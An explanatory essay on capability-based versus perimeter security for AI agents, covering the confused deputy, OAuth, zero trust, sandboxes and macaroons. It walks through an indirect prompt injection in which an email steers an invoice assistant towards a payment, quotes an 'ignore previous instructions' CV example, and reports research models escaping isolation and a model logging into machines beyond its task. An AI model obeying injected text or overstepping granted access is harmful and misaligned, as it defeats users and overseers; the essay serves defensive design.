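# Capability-based security and perimeter security for autonomous AI agents

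## What agents, permissions and capabilities are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions towards a goal and carrying them out through other software. It may read mail, edit files, query databases, run code or move money. Each of these actions requires access, and someone has to decide how much the agent gets.

A perimeter control admits a caller by its identity, role, key or network location, then lets it act freely within that grant. Examples include an API key (a secret string that a program presents to an online service), a job role in a company directory and a walled-off segment of a network. A capability is an unforgeable reference or token that names a resource and authorises specified actions on it. For example, a capability to read one mail folder lets the program holding it read that folder and nothing else. Both ideas are much older than language models.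 Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), trace the capability model to a 1966 paper by Dennis and van Horn on running several programs on one machine.

### The agent loop

An agent's model only produces text, and a surrounding program called the runtime carries out any actions, such as opening a file or accessing a bank account. The runtime gives the model the user's request and a tool menu, which lists each tool's name, description and arguments. The model responds with a structured request, for instance to search a mailbox for the word "invoice". The runtime runs that search on the mail server, adds the result to the model's existing text input, and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or something else stops it.

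Each such request is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines the term broadly as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or send something. This includes reads, which matter because strangers can leave text for the model in places it reads, such as an inbox. One study cited in the review found 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

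Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox. Four parties take part:

- the user, who wants the summary;
- the model, which picks the tool calls;
- the runtime, which holds the mailbox credentials and makes the connection;
- the mail service, which receives the request.

In older software, the programmer decides in advance which calls the program will make, so an administrator can limit its account to the permissions those calls need. With an agent, the model picks each action, but the runtime that carries it out holds the credentials. A mail service, for example, deals only with the runtime. Real deployments also have an operator, who configures the agent and supplies its credentials, and often sub-agents, which are additional model loops that take over parts of the job.

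According to *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the resulting weakness is that agents merge two decisions that security systems normally keep separate, choosing an action and determining whether anyone has authorised it. The credentials often stay valid for a whole session, so whatever the model proposes goes through.

### Identity, permission and authority

Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that request may go ahead. They are easy to confuse because a system that has authenticated a requester often behaves as if it had also authorised the request. Surapani and colleagues explain that a static API key is a bearer secret, so anyone who has it gets in, and the service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. OAuth is a standard that lets a user allow one service to act on another. Tokens of the OAuth family are better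 because they carry "scopes" that limit what the bearer can do. But a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient, the content or the task.

The word "permission" causes similar confusion. A program's permissions are what it may do directly, while its authority includes every effect it can bring about, directly or through other programs. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two programs, Alice and Bob, and a password file. Alice has permission to read the file and to talk to Bob, but Bob has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can learn what the file contains without either program breaking a rule of the system, so Bob has authority to read it.

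An administrator can list a system's permissions, but authority also depends on how the programs behave, which the list doesn't show. Miller and Shapiro point out that an analyst who knows only the permissions can be sure Bob cannot reach the file if no path leads from him to it. If there is a path, the analyst can conclude only that Bob might reach the file. Knowing how Alice behaves can rule out some of these cases. This is much harder when Alice is a language model, because what it passes on depends on what it has just read.

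### The access matrix

The standard picture of permissions is the access matrix, which goes back to Lampson (1971), in *Protection*. It has a row for each program and a column for each resource, and each cell lists what that program may do with that resource. Here is one for the invoice assistant and a sub-agent that handles finance:

| | Inbox | Summary file | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice assistant | read | write | – |
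| Finance sub-agent | – | read | pay |

Each column is an access-control list, which the system stores with the resource. The bank account's list has a single entry, which lets the finance sub-agent pay. Each row is a capability list, which belongs to the program. The invoice assistant's row has one capability to read the inbox and another to write the summary file.

Columns and rows contain the same information, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects the common view that this makes the two kinds of system equivalent. It argues that a matrix records permissions at one moment, while a working system also needs rules for changing them, and the two designs have different rules. An access-control list has to name the programs it admits, and somebody has to keep the names up to date. Administrators therefore tend to list user accounts, which change slowly, rather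 than individual running programs, which come and go all the time. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no access-list system that treated individual running programs as separate subjects.

They also find a difference in how programs refer to resources. Under an access-control list, a program identifies the resource it wants separately, typically by a file name, and the name carries no rights. A capability both identifies the resource and authorises access to it. The strict form of this design, which includes rules about how programs may pass capabilities to one another, is called the object-capability model. A company once lost its billing records because its system separated the name of a file from the right to use it.

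The matrix above also doesn't show the authority an agent has through other agents. The invoice assistant's cell under "Bank account" is empty, so it has no permission to pay anyone. But it can send requests to the finance sub-agent. If the sub-agent carries out every request it receives, the invoice assistant has authority over the bank account.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves the presenter's right to access an object. The tutorial also sets out eight design principles, and Levchenko's university course slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page that lists them. Two of the eight come up constantly in arguments about agents.

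Least privilege is the principle that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first reason Saltzer and Schroeder give for it is that a program with fewer rights does less damage when an accident or error occurs. Another is that investigators have fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

Miller and Shapiro noticed that "privilege" here could mean permission or authority, and that the two readings differ enormously. They also show that the least privilege a program needs depends on how it receives its instructions. On a Unix system, the command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to a copying program. The program has to open the files itself, and the user might have named any file, so it needs access to all the user's files. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the same copy, but here the user's command shell opens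 the two files and gives `cat` the open connections. `cat` needs no other access, although Unix gives it all the user's access anyway. An agent that receives the instruction "summarise the invoices" and a password for the whole mailbox is in the same position as `cp`.

Surapani and colleagues break least privilege for agents into several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has picked, what arguments it passes (such as the recipient or the amount), how much of a tool's output goes back to the model, and what a sub-agent inherits. The invoice assistant could satisfy the principle on some levels and fail it on others, for example by having only a mail tool, but one that can also send.

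Complete mediation means that the system checks every access when a program attempts it. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted this to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. An agent that gets approval at the start of a session and then relies on it for an hour raises the same concern.

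The principle also requires, in their words, "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". This is mostly a matter of passwords and cryptography for a program with fixed code, but it is not obvious what the source of an agent's request is, as the rest of the invoice example will show.

### The compiler that destroyed the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" that took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

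Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

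The same directory held the billing records in a file named BILL. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed it because of the compiler's home files licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers found those useful. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL in particular, but then somebody would have to change the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until somebody granted the licence, and to notice the problem, that person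 would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's inability to indicate whose authority it was using. It wrote statistics on Tymshare's authority and debugging output on the customer's. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. By then, the conditions under which a program could open a file were so complicated that writing them down took fourteen "ands" and "ors".

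A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. The trick is easy when a program has ambient authority, meaning authority it can use just by naming an object, because of the program's identity or where it runs. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors without keys, where doors open for anyone who qualifies. People in that world never select a key, which keeps them from choosing the wrong one but also from holding one back.

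With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability to STAT, and the customer would pass the compiler a capability to the debugging file instead of the file's name. A customer without a capability to BILL could not pass one to the compiler.

Miller and colleagues simplify the story by giving the compiler direct permission to write to BILL. I think the original is more instructive about permissions granted by directory. Nobody at Tymshare had decided that the compiler should write to the billing file, but it could do so because it had permission to write to files in the SYSX directory, where the billing file was stored.

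They also caution that a program that holds separate capabilities but tries each in turn until one works is still easy to trick. Capabilities let a deputy keep the authority it gets from each party separate, but the deputy has to do this itself. The Tymshare compiler could have done so because fixed code determined where each output went. A language model that holds one capability to read mail and another to make payments has no such code to keep their uses separate.

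### The invoice that asks for money

Surapani and colleagues trace the same failure through an agent system, using the inbox of invoices:

1. The user asks the assistant to summarise the invoices.
2. The assistant reads a message that contains text from an outsider.
3. The text asks for something other than a summary, such as a payment.
4. The assistant passes the request to the finance sub-agent, without passing on that the user had authorised only reading.
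5. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential.
6. The bank authenticates the credential and pays. Nothing in the request tells it that an email from a stranger set the payment off.

The text in the email corresponds to the file name BILL, and the sub-agent's bank credential corresponds to the home files licence. The bank may well check every request it receives, as complete mediation requires, but the check correctly identifies the source as the company's own runtime and doesn't show that the email prompted the request.

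Surapani and colleagues see three differences from the classic case. A probabilistic model, whose behaviour changes with the text it reads, has replaced the compiler's fixed code. Authority is spread across users, operators, runtimes, sub-agents and services, rather than held on one machine as it was at Tymshare. The attacker's instructions are hidden in a document or email, so the attacker makes no explicit request that a system could inspect and refuse.

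The text in step 3 is a prompt injection, which is text in the content an agent reads that steers it towards actions its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something it will later process.

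The post's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no place for such a fix, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in line between instructions and data. David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

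That argument is based on how the models work and is not a proof. Surapani and colleagues accept that training demonstrably reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions. But the bank in step 6 pays on any valid credential, so it will still pay any unauthorised request that reaches it with one. David C advises assuming that, at worst, an injection can do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the invoice assistant, the worst case therefore depends first on whether its requests can reach the bank, and only then on how well the model ignores instructions from strangers.

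None of this requires an attacker. A user who writes "summarise and send the report" has stated a goal, and the model has to infer the operations, including who should get the report. An assistant might find an overdue invoice and have it paid, even with no malicious text in the inbox. Surapani and colleagues also cite a survey of reward hacking, in which agents satisfy the objective measured in training but defeat the one their designers intended. They assume only that models are "unreliable authorization subjects", not that they are malicious. They conclude that an enforcement point, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call, should make the final decision. Their reasoning is close to the original case for least privilege, which was about accidents.

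### Three meanings of "capability"

Papers in this field use the word "capability" for three things: a token of authority, a tool available to an agent, and something a model is able to do. Surapani and colleagues use all three meanings. They call web services and database queries "ordinary capabilities", describe capability-based security as treating "unforgeable references as authority", and say that earlier surveys cover "LLM agent capabilities". In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, the agent's request names a capability, meaning an entry in a catalogue of tools, and if the request passes the checks, the agent receives a capability, meaning a signed token.

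Operating systems use the word "capability" in another sense. "POSIX capabilities" are a fixed set of flags on a running program, one of which lets the program change the owner of any file on the machine. Miller and colleagues do not count these as capabilities in the security sense, because a fixed set of flags cannot single out one file. They also object to the popular image of a capability as a key or ticket, because a person can copy a key for anyone, whereas in the systems they have in mind a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has access to.

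In capability-based security, a capability is an unforgeable reference or token that names a resource and authorises specified actions on it. A claim that a product "restricts the agent's capabilities" could mean that the agent gets narrower tokens, fewer tools or a weaker model. Removing some tools leaves the others as powerful as they were, and a weaker model with the company's bank credential can still empty the account.

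## The case for guarding the boundary around the agent

Most organisations already have controls that determine whether a program can reach the bank. They issue keys and accounts, assign roles, divide up their networks and run risky software inside closed environments. Defenders of these controls want to apply them to agents as they would to any other software. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that many of the problems with agents "are the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades", and that the basic standards for dealing with them already exist.

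### Keys, tokens and roles

An API key is the simplest of these controls because the service checks only that the key is valid. NIST points out that a key usually gives access to an entire service, and that developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs, where other people and programs can find them.

OAuth replaces the key with a token that the user approves. When the invoice assistant needs the mailbox, the runtime sends the user to the mail provider's login page. The user signs in and sees the access the assistant is requesting, such as permission to read mail. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token with that scope and an expiry time. The runtime attaches the token to each request, and the mail service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired and that its scope covers the operation. The assistant never learns the user's password, and the user can revoke the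 token without changing the password.

To counter token theft, NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes a token usable only with a private key held by the rightful program. This defeats many thefts, but it doesn't help against prompt injection, because the hijacked assistant's runtime is the rightful program and holds the key.

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "accounts clerk", and assigns the role to individual accounts. Attribute-based access control instead uses a rule to determine access. The rule can draw on attributes of the requester, the resource, the action and the circumstances, according to Surapani and colleagues. For example, a company could allow finance staff to open payment records only during working hours and only from company laptops.

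### Networks and sandboxes

Network controls allow or block connections based on where they come from and where they are going. An administrator divides the company's network into segments and puts firewalls between them, so that a machine in the office segment cannot connect to the payment servers. An outbound allowlist names the outside destinations that programs in a segment may contact, and the firewall blocks connections to any others. The firewall usually cannot inspect the content of a connection, because the two ends encrypt it.

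A sandbox is a closed environment for running code. Programs reach files, devices and the network through the operating system, which refuses a sandboxed program access to anything outside a set boundary. A container, a common lightweight sandbox, shares the host machine's operating system but has its own files and processes. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so code that takes over that operating system must still get past another barrier to reach the host.

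Both kinds of boundary also constrain code that acts without going through a tool interface. A coding agent typically has a tool that runs shell commands. If it uses the tool to start a script it has just written, a check on tool calls covers only that command. The script may then open hundreds of files and connections without another tool call, but the sandbox and the firewall apply to each one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule requiring strong sandboxes for workloads that run model-written code and for software that could be compromised by processing a model's output.

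| Control | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| API key | whether the key is valid | at each request |
| OAuth token | whether the token is genuine, in date and covers the operation | at each request, after the user has approved the scope once |
| Role | whether the account's role includes the operation | at each request |
| Attribute rule | facts about the requester, resource, action and circumstances | at each request or at the start of a session |
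| Outbound allowlist | the destination | when a program opens a connection |
| Sandbox | whether a file, device or address lies inside the boundary | whenever code tries to use one |

Most of these checks happen often, so the common criticism that a perimeter checks just once is only partly fair. But even a role check on every payment still lets through any payment the role allows.

### Why defenders start with the boundary

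Guarding the boundary does not require changes to old services. A payment system that accepts only a username and password cannot read a finer-grained grant of permission, but a company can still move it to its own network segment and allow only one machine to connect to it.

An administrator can also set a boundary without knowing the agent's task in advance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Deciding what the machine should never touch is easier, because it doesn't depend on what the user will request. The resulting rule applies to every task, including one the agent has misunderstood or an attacker has planted.

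Identity controls make it easier to establish who did what. NIST objects to the common practice of giving an agent the user's own password, because the agent can then impersonate the user and nobody can reliably tell their actions apart. It wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it. An administrator can then trace what the agent did and shut it off without locking the user out.

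The drawback is coarseness, because a boundary that serves every task must allow the access that the most demanding one needs. NIST acknowledges that broad roles remain common even in organisations with modern systems, partly because of "entitlements creep", the slow build-up of permissions that nobody removes. An employee with too much access may never use most of it, but agents work faster and try more routes to a goal. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may delete an entire dataset or codebase while pursuing its goal.

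### Zero trust

Under traditional perimeter security, anyone who got past the company firewall and logged in could use a broad range of resources inside. An attacker who broke into one machine could then go on to others, which NIST's guide *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) calls "lateral movement". The best-known reform, zero trust, grew out of the idea of relying less on network location. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicised that idea in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust".

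Rose and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airport. Passengers pass through one security checkpoint, and after that everyone near the boarding gates counts as trusted. The checkpoint can't apply further rules to people who have gone through it. Zero trust moves the checkpoints closer to the resources, which shrinks the area of assumed trust behind each one.

For a finance sub-agent that wants to use a payment system, access would work like this:

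1. The sub-agent's request goes to an enforcement point in front of the payment system.
2. A component called the policy engine applies the company's rules to information about the requester, and grants or denies access.
3. If the answer is yes, a second component, the policy administrator, issues any credential the session needs and has the enforcement point open the connection.
4. The enforcement point monitors the connection, and closes it when the session ends or the policy engine withdraws its approval.

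The policy engine can use much more than a password. Rose and colleagues list the account and its attributes, the software versions on the requesting machine, the time, earlier behaviour and any departure from it. Network location is also one piece of evidence among several. Nearly all of this describes the requester and its surroundings, so zero trust still decides largely by identity, though it defines identity much more broadly. In the invoice example, the finance sub-agent has the right account, runs on an up-to-date server and makes payments all day, so the fraudulent payment would pass unless its timing or some other feature looked unusual.

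The guide is also ambiguous about how often to check access. It defines zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions", but one of its seven tenets grants access per session and allows the requester to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". Under the looser reading, an agent could make one payment or fifty in a single approved session with the payment system.

Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to keep perimeter security alongside zero trust, which they recommend introducing step by step.

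### Agents in the cloud and in government guidance

Large cloud platforms can treat an agent much like any other program. An administrator gives the program a role, the platform issues it temporary credentials, and the cloud services check its requests against the role's policy. NIST reports that many vendors are now building registries of agents, credentials for them and ways for users to delegate rights to them. These measures address password sharing but do less to limit how much an agent can access, because an agent that keeps one role for all its work has the same rights for every task.

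NIST describes a common arrangement in which an agent on an employee's computer runs under the employee's local account, so it can impersonate the employee and use the same broad access. NIST suggests running such agents in a tightly controlled container. It also warns against relying on approval prompts to make up for loose permissions, since people who see too many prompts start to click "allow" without reading them.

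American government guidance on this is still at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to find out how far existing identity standards can serve agents. These standards include OAuth, which MCP already uses, and SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running programs. They also plan to apply the zero trust guide. The project covers agents inside organisations, where administrators have some control, but not agents from untrusted outsiders.

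*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of the paper's authors, reports over 600 formal responses. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the project, has published a summary of them. In November 2026, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI".) The practice guide that Booth and colleagues promised, with worked examples from NIST's laboratories, has not yet appeared.

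### Training without the internet

OpenAI has put unusually heavy barriers around the models it is training. It rebuilt them after research models got out of their isolated environments in July 2026 and, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), again in September. OpenAI described the new barriers on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

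*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of that document by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three nested barriers. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the work from the computer underneath, and a network and cloud boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

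OpenAI's reasoning is close to the general case for perimeters. The company says that, given the current state of research, it cannot rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm from models in training. These models have not finished their safety training, and they may work in very large groups. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. No person reviews each of the huge number of operations involved in training, but a network boundary applies to all of them, whatever each agent is trying to do.

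A central system called the Control Room can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the Control Room fails, output from frontier research jobs also stops. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the infrastructure briefly caches a job's permission to run. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about caching permission checks in 1975. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

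In August OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. According to 日本時事新聞, the July incident convinced OpenAI that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, so it now monitors them in nearly all uses.

The isolation also ends when a model starts ordinary work. Before public release, OpenAI's employees use new models in their own jobs, with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk, and at this stage it relies more on alignment, monitoring and automatic review of risky actions than on isolation. Training can happen offline because a developer can bring the tasks and their materials inside the boundary, but a model that helps staff with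 live systems needs access to those systems.

OpenAI gives an example of what a boundary can still do at that point. While replaying earlier internal tasks to test new monitoring, it found that a model had noticed a missing resource and started exploring. The model logged in to other machines in its owner's part of the cluster without a good reason, and tried to log in to other employees' machines but failed. OpenAI judged the episode low severity. Access rules that separate one employee's machines from another's would produce this pattern, because they don't specify which of the owner's machines a task needs.

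### The invoice assistant behind a good perimeter

Suppose a careful administrator sets up the invoice assistant. It runs in a sandbox under its own account, with an OAuth token that can only read mail and expires within the hour. The outbound allowlist contains the mail service, the model provider and the finance sub-agent. Only the sub-agent's role includes payments, and only its machine can connect to the bank.

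A malicious email can now do much less. If the assistant follows an instruction to upload the inbox to a website, the firewall drops the connection. If it tries to forward the messages to a stranger, the mail service rejects the request because the token doesn't cover sending. A script that searches for saved passwords can find only the sandbox's files. The assistant can't pay anyone directly because it has no bank credential and no route to the bank. If it has no other business with the finance sub-agent, the administrator can also take the sub-agent off the allowlist, so that the email's request for money can't reach it. For an assistant that only writes summaries, these controls probably provide most of the protection the bank account needs, and they don't require anyone to predict what the emails will say.

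But many companies will want the same assistant to get bills paid, so the route to the sub-agent has to stay open. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices on Monday, but only to summarise them on Tuesday. The account, role and network route are the same on both days, so if an email triggers a payment request on Tuesday, the request passes every check that Monday's requests passed. The controls cannot record the purpose of the task. As one reader commented under NIST's post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

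Rules that depend on what happened earlier in a task are similarly hard to enforce. The company might want payments to go out only after a manager has approved the invoice, or want none to go out once the assistant has read mail from outside the company. The mail service records the reading and the bank records the payment, but neither has the whole sequence, and an ordinary token or role doesn't carry history from one to the other.

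Payees are somewhat easier to restrict. A role that allows payments normally covers every payee. The bank may let the company keep a list of approved payees, which would block payments to anyone else. But the list has to include every regular supplier, so it wouldn't stop the agent from paying twice if one of them sent the same invoice again with a note asking for immediate payment. An attribute rule could cap the amount if the payment system exposes it to the rule, but the cap would have to be high enough for the largest legitimate bill.

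Identity specialists are working on narrower grants. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces a fixed scope with a structured description of what the program may do. For a payment, the description can include the amount and the payee. A token that allows one such payment is already close to a capability. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so that rights can narrow at each hand-over.

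## The case for replacing standing access with capabilities

The classical argument for capabilities is that a program should have no standing access, meaning access it keeps whether or not its current job needs it. It should start with very little access and receive further rights along with the requests that require them. For example, a token that allows one payment to one payee is useless once that payment is made.

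In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described a computer that runs many people's programs at once and has to stop them interfering with each other. Each computation has a list of capabilities, called the C-list. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as only execute it or read and write it. The entry also records whether the computation owns the object. An owner can delete a segment and grant or deny other computations access to it.

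The operating system keeps the list, and a program uses a capability by giving its position in the list. A request for a word in segment 3 refers to the third entry on the requesting program's list, and another program's segment 3 may be a different piece of memory. A program can't request a segment that is missing from its list, because it has no number for that segment.

### The compiler with capabilities

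In Hardy's capability version of the Tymshare story, the compiler holds a capability to its statistics file, STAT, and each customer passes it another for the debugging output. A customer who knows only the name BILL cannot direct output to that file, because a name is not a capability. Nobody has to write a rule about BILL or its directory. A customer with a legitimate capability to another file in that directory can still use it for output, which one of the fixes Hardy rejected would have prevented.

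Miller and colleagues call the underlying property "no designation without authority". In a system with this property, pointing to a resource always conveys the right to use it, so a program can't end up using one party's right on a resource that another party chose.

The confused deputy problem can return, though, if programmers build a new naming scheme on top of the capabilities. Suppose the compiler also let customers select one of its own files for the output by typing a number. A customer could then type the number for STAT and ruin the statistics without holding a capability to STAT.

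### How references spread

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral dissertation, sets out the rules of the object-capability model. The system consists of objects, each of which combines some code with references to other objects. An object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference it holds, and messages can carry further references. There are four ways for a program called Bob to obtain a reference to a resource called Carol:

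- Initial conditions: Bob already holds the reference when the system starts.
- Parenthood: Bob creates Carol, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- Endowment: Alice, which already holds a reference to Carol, creates Bob with that reference built in.
- Introduction: Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing the reference to Carol.

Authority can therefore spread only along references that already exist, or in Miller's phrase, "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects start with no references between them, they stay separate, because nothing can create the first reference from one to the other. Initial conditions can't supply it, since the groups started out separate. An object that creates another gains a reference only to a new member of its own group, and it can endow the new object only with references it already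 holds, which also stay within the group. An introducer needs references to both parties, so it could introduce members of different groups only if a reference already joined those groups.

If a few objects do hold references into both groups, their behavior determines what passes between the groups. Suppose the finance sub-agent is the only program that connects the invoice assistant to the bank account. An auditor who wants to know whether an email can cause a payment then needs to study only that program.

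The argument also assumes that programs cannot get references any other way. A C++ program can effectively forge a reference by turning a number into a pointer. Java objects can communicate through shared variables without holding references to each other. Neither language satisfies the model unless programmers accept extra restrictions.

### Narrowing a grant and taking it back

A plain reference gives full, permanent access to an object. To grant less, a program can create a second object that controls access to the first. Suppose the finance sub-agent holds a reference to the bank account and needs a helper program to pay one supplier. It creates a forwarder that passes a payment request to the account only if the payee is that supplier and the amount is below £500. The helper gets a reference to the forwarder but not to the account. It can add a stricter forwarder before passing the access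 on, but it can't loosen the limits, because every request still goes through the original forwarder. Passing on a capability with equal or narrower rights is called attenuation.

Revocation works similarly. David Redell described the method, now known as the caretaker, in 1974. In Miller's version, the sub-agent creates two objects that share a switch. The caretaker forwards messages to the account while the switch is on, and the gate turns the switch on or off. The sub-agent gives the helper the caretaker and keeps the gate. When the sub-agent turns the switch off, the helper still holds a reference to the caretaker, but the caretaker no longer forwards messages. Any program that received the caretaker from the helper loses access at the same moment.

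A caretaker fails if the object behind it gives out direct references to itself. If the account returned one, the helper could use it to bypass the switch. Miller's remedy is a membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it, in either direction, in its own caretaker and controls all the caretakers with one switch. A membrane doesn't wrap plain data, because revoking access can't erase what a program already knows. For example, a program that loses access to a mailbox keeps every message it has already copied.

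Intermediaries also make audits harder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal by Karger and Herbert to give security officers a list of every program with permission to access a compromised object. A program that reached the object through a caretaker would not be on the list, because its permission is for the caretaker. A list of permissions therefore becomes less useful to investigators as programmers limit access more carefully in this way.

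### Macaroons

Within one machine, an operating system or programming language can keep programs from forging references. Separate machines have no such common platform and can exchange only bits, so a capability sent between them has to be a string of bits that outsiders can't guess or alter.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a token of this kind for cloud services (*Macaroons*, 2014). A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of caveats, which are conditions that must hold whenever someone uses the token. Any holder can add a caveat without contacting the service that issued the token, but can't remove one.

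The construction uses an HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short signature. Without the key, nobody can produce the right signature for a message. Each signature in a macaroon serves as the key for the next. Their own example is a storage service, but a macaroon for the invoice assistant's mailbox would work the same way. Here `K` is a secret key that only the mail service knows, and `id` is a random number that identifies the token:

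| Who adds it | Text added | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | `id` | `s0 = HMAC(K, id)` |
| Runtime | `folder = invoices` | `s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = invoices")` |
| Runtime | `operation = read` | `s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")` |
| Runtime, before a sub-agent uses it | `time < 17:00` | `s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 17:00")` |

The sub-agent's token contains `id`, the three caveats and `s3`, but none of the earlier signatures. When a request arrives with this token, the mail service recomputes the chain from `K` and compares the result with `s3`. If they match, it checks each caveat against the request.

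Suppose the sub-agent deletes the last caveat so that it can keep reading after five o'clock. The token would then need the signature `s2`, which nobody can compute from `s3`. Adding a looser caveat, such as `time < 20:00`, doesn't help either, because the service enforces every caveat, including the earlier deadline.

A caveat can also require evidence from a third party. Birgisson and colleagues regard these "third-party caveats" as their main innovation. The runtime could use one to require fresh proof from the company's login service that the user is still signed in, or proof from a revocation service that nobody has cancelled the token. The revocation check lets the company withdraw access without passing every request through a caretaker. Birgisson and colleagues also suggest using tokens that may last only seconds.

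Macaroons work only if the service that receives them supports them. Only that service can verify the signatures, because only it has the key, and it must also be able to evaluate the caveats. A mail service that doesn't have folders can't enforce `folder = invoices`.

### Three old objections

*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, disputes the long-standing criticisms that capabilities are just access-control lists in another form, that nobody can revoke them, and that they can't confine a program.

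The argument that access-control lists and capabilities are equivalent starts from the access matrix, whose columns and rows hold the same information. Miller and colleagues point out that the two designs differ in who can edit the entries, as well as in naming and rules for change. Under an access-control list, anyone who can change one program's access to a file can usually change everyone's, because the entries are all on the file's list. In a capability system, a program manages the capabilities on its own list. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later modelled both designs in a simple programming language and proved them fundamentally different. Access-control lists do keep one practical advantage, which is that an owner can see who has direct access to a file by reading its list.

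The revocation objection is that once a program holds a capability, nobody else can take it away. Miller and colleagues accept this but point to the caretaker, an intermediary that can make the capability useless without removing it. Jerry Leichter complained on a cryptography mailing list in 2015 that they "cheat" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. His complaint has little force against the caretaker, which is an ordinary object and needs no new features. But the program granting access has to create the caretaker beforehand, because it can't recall a direct reference it has already given out.

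If the network connection fails, an order to turn off a caretaker on another machine may never arrive, and access continues. Miller suggests a dead man's switch, which disables the caretaker if it loses contact with the machine that controls it for a set time. Access can then continue for at most that long after the order is sent.

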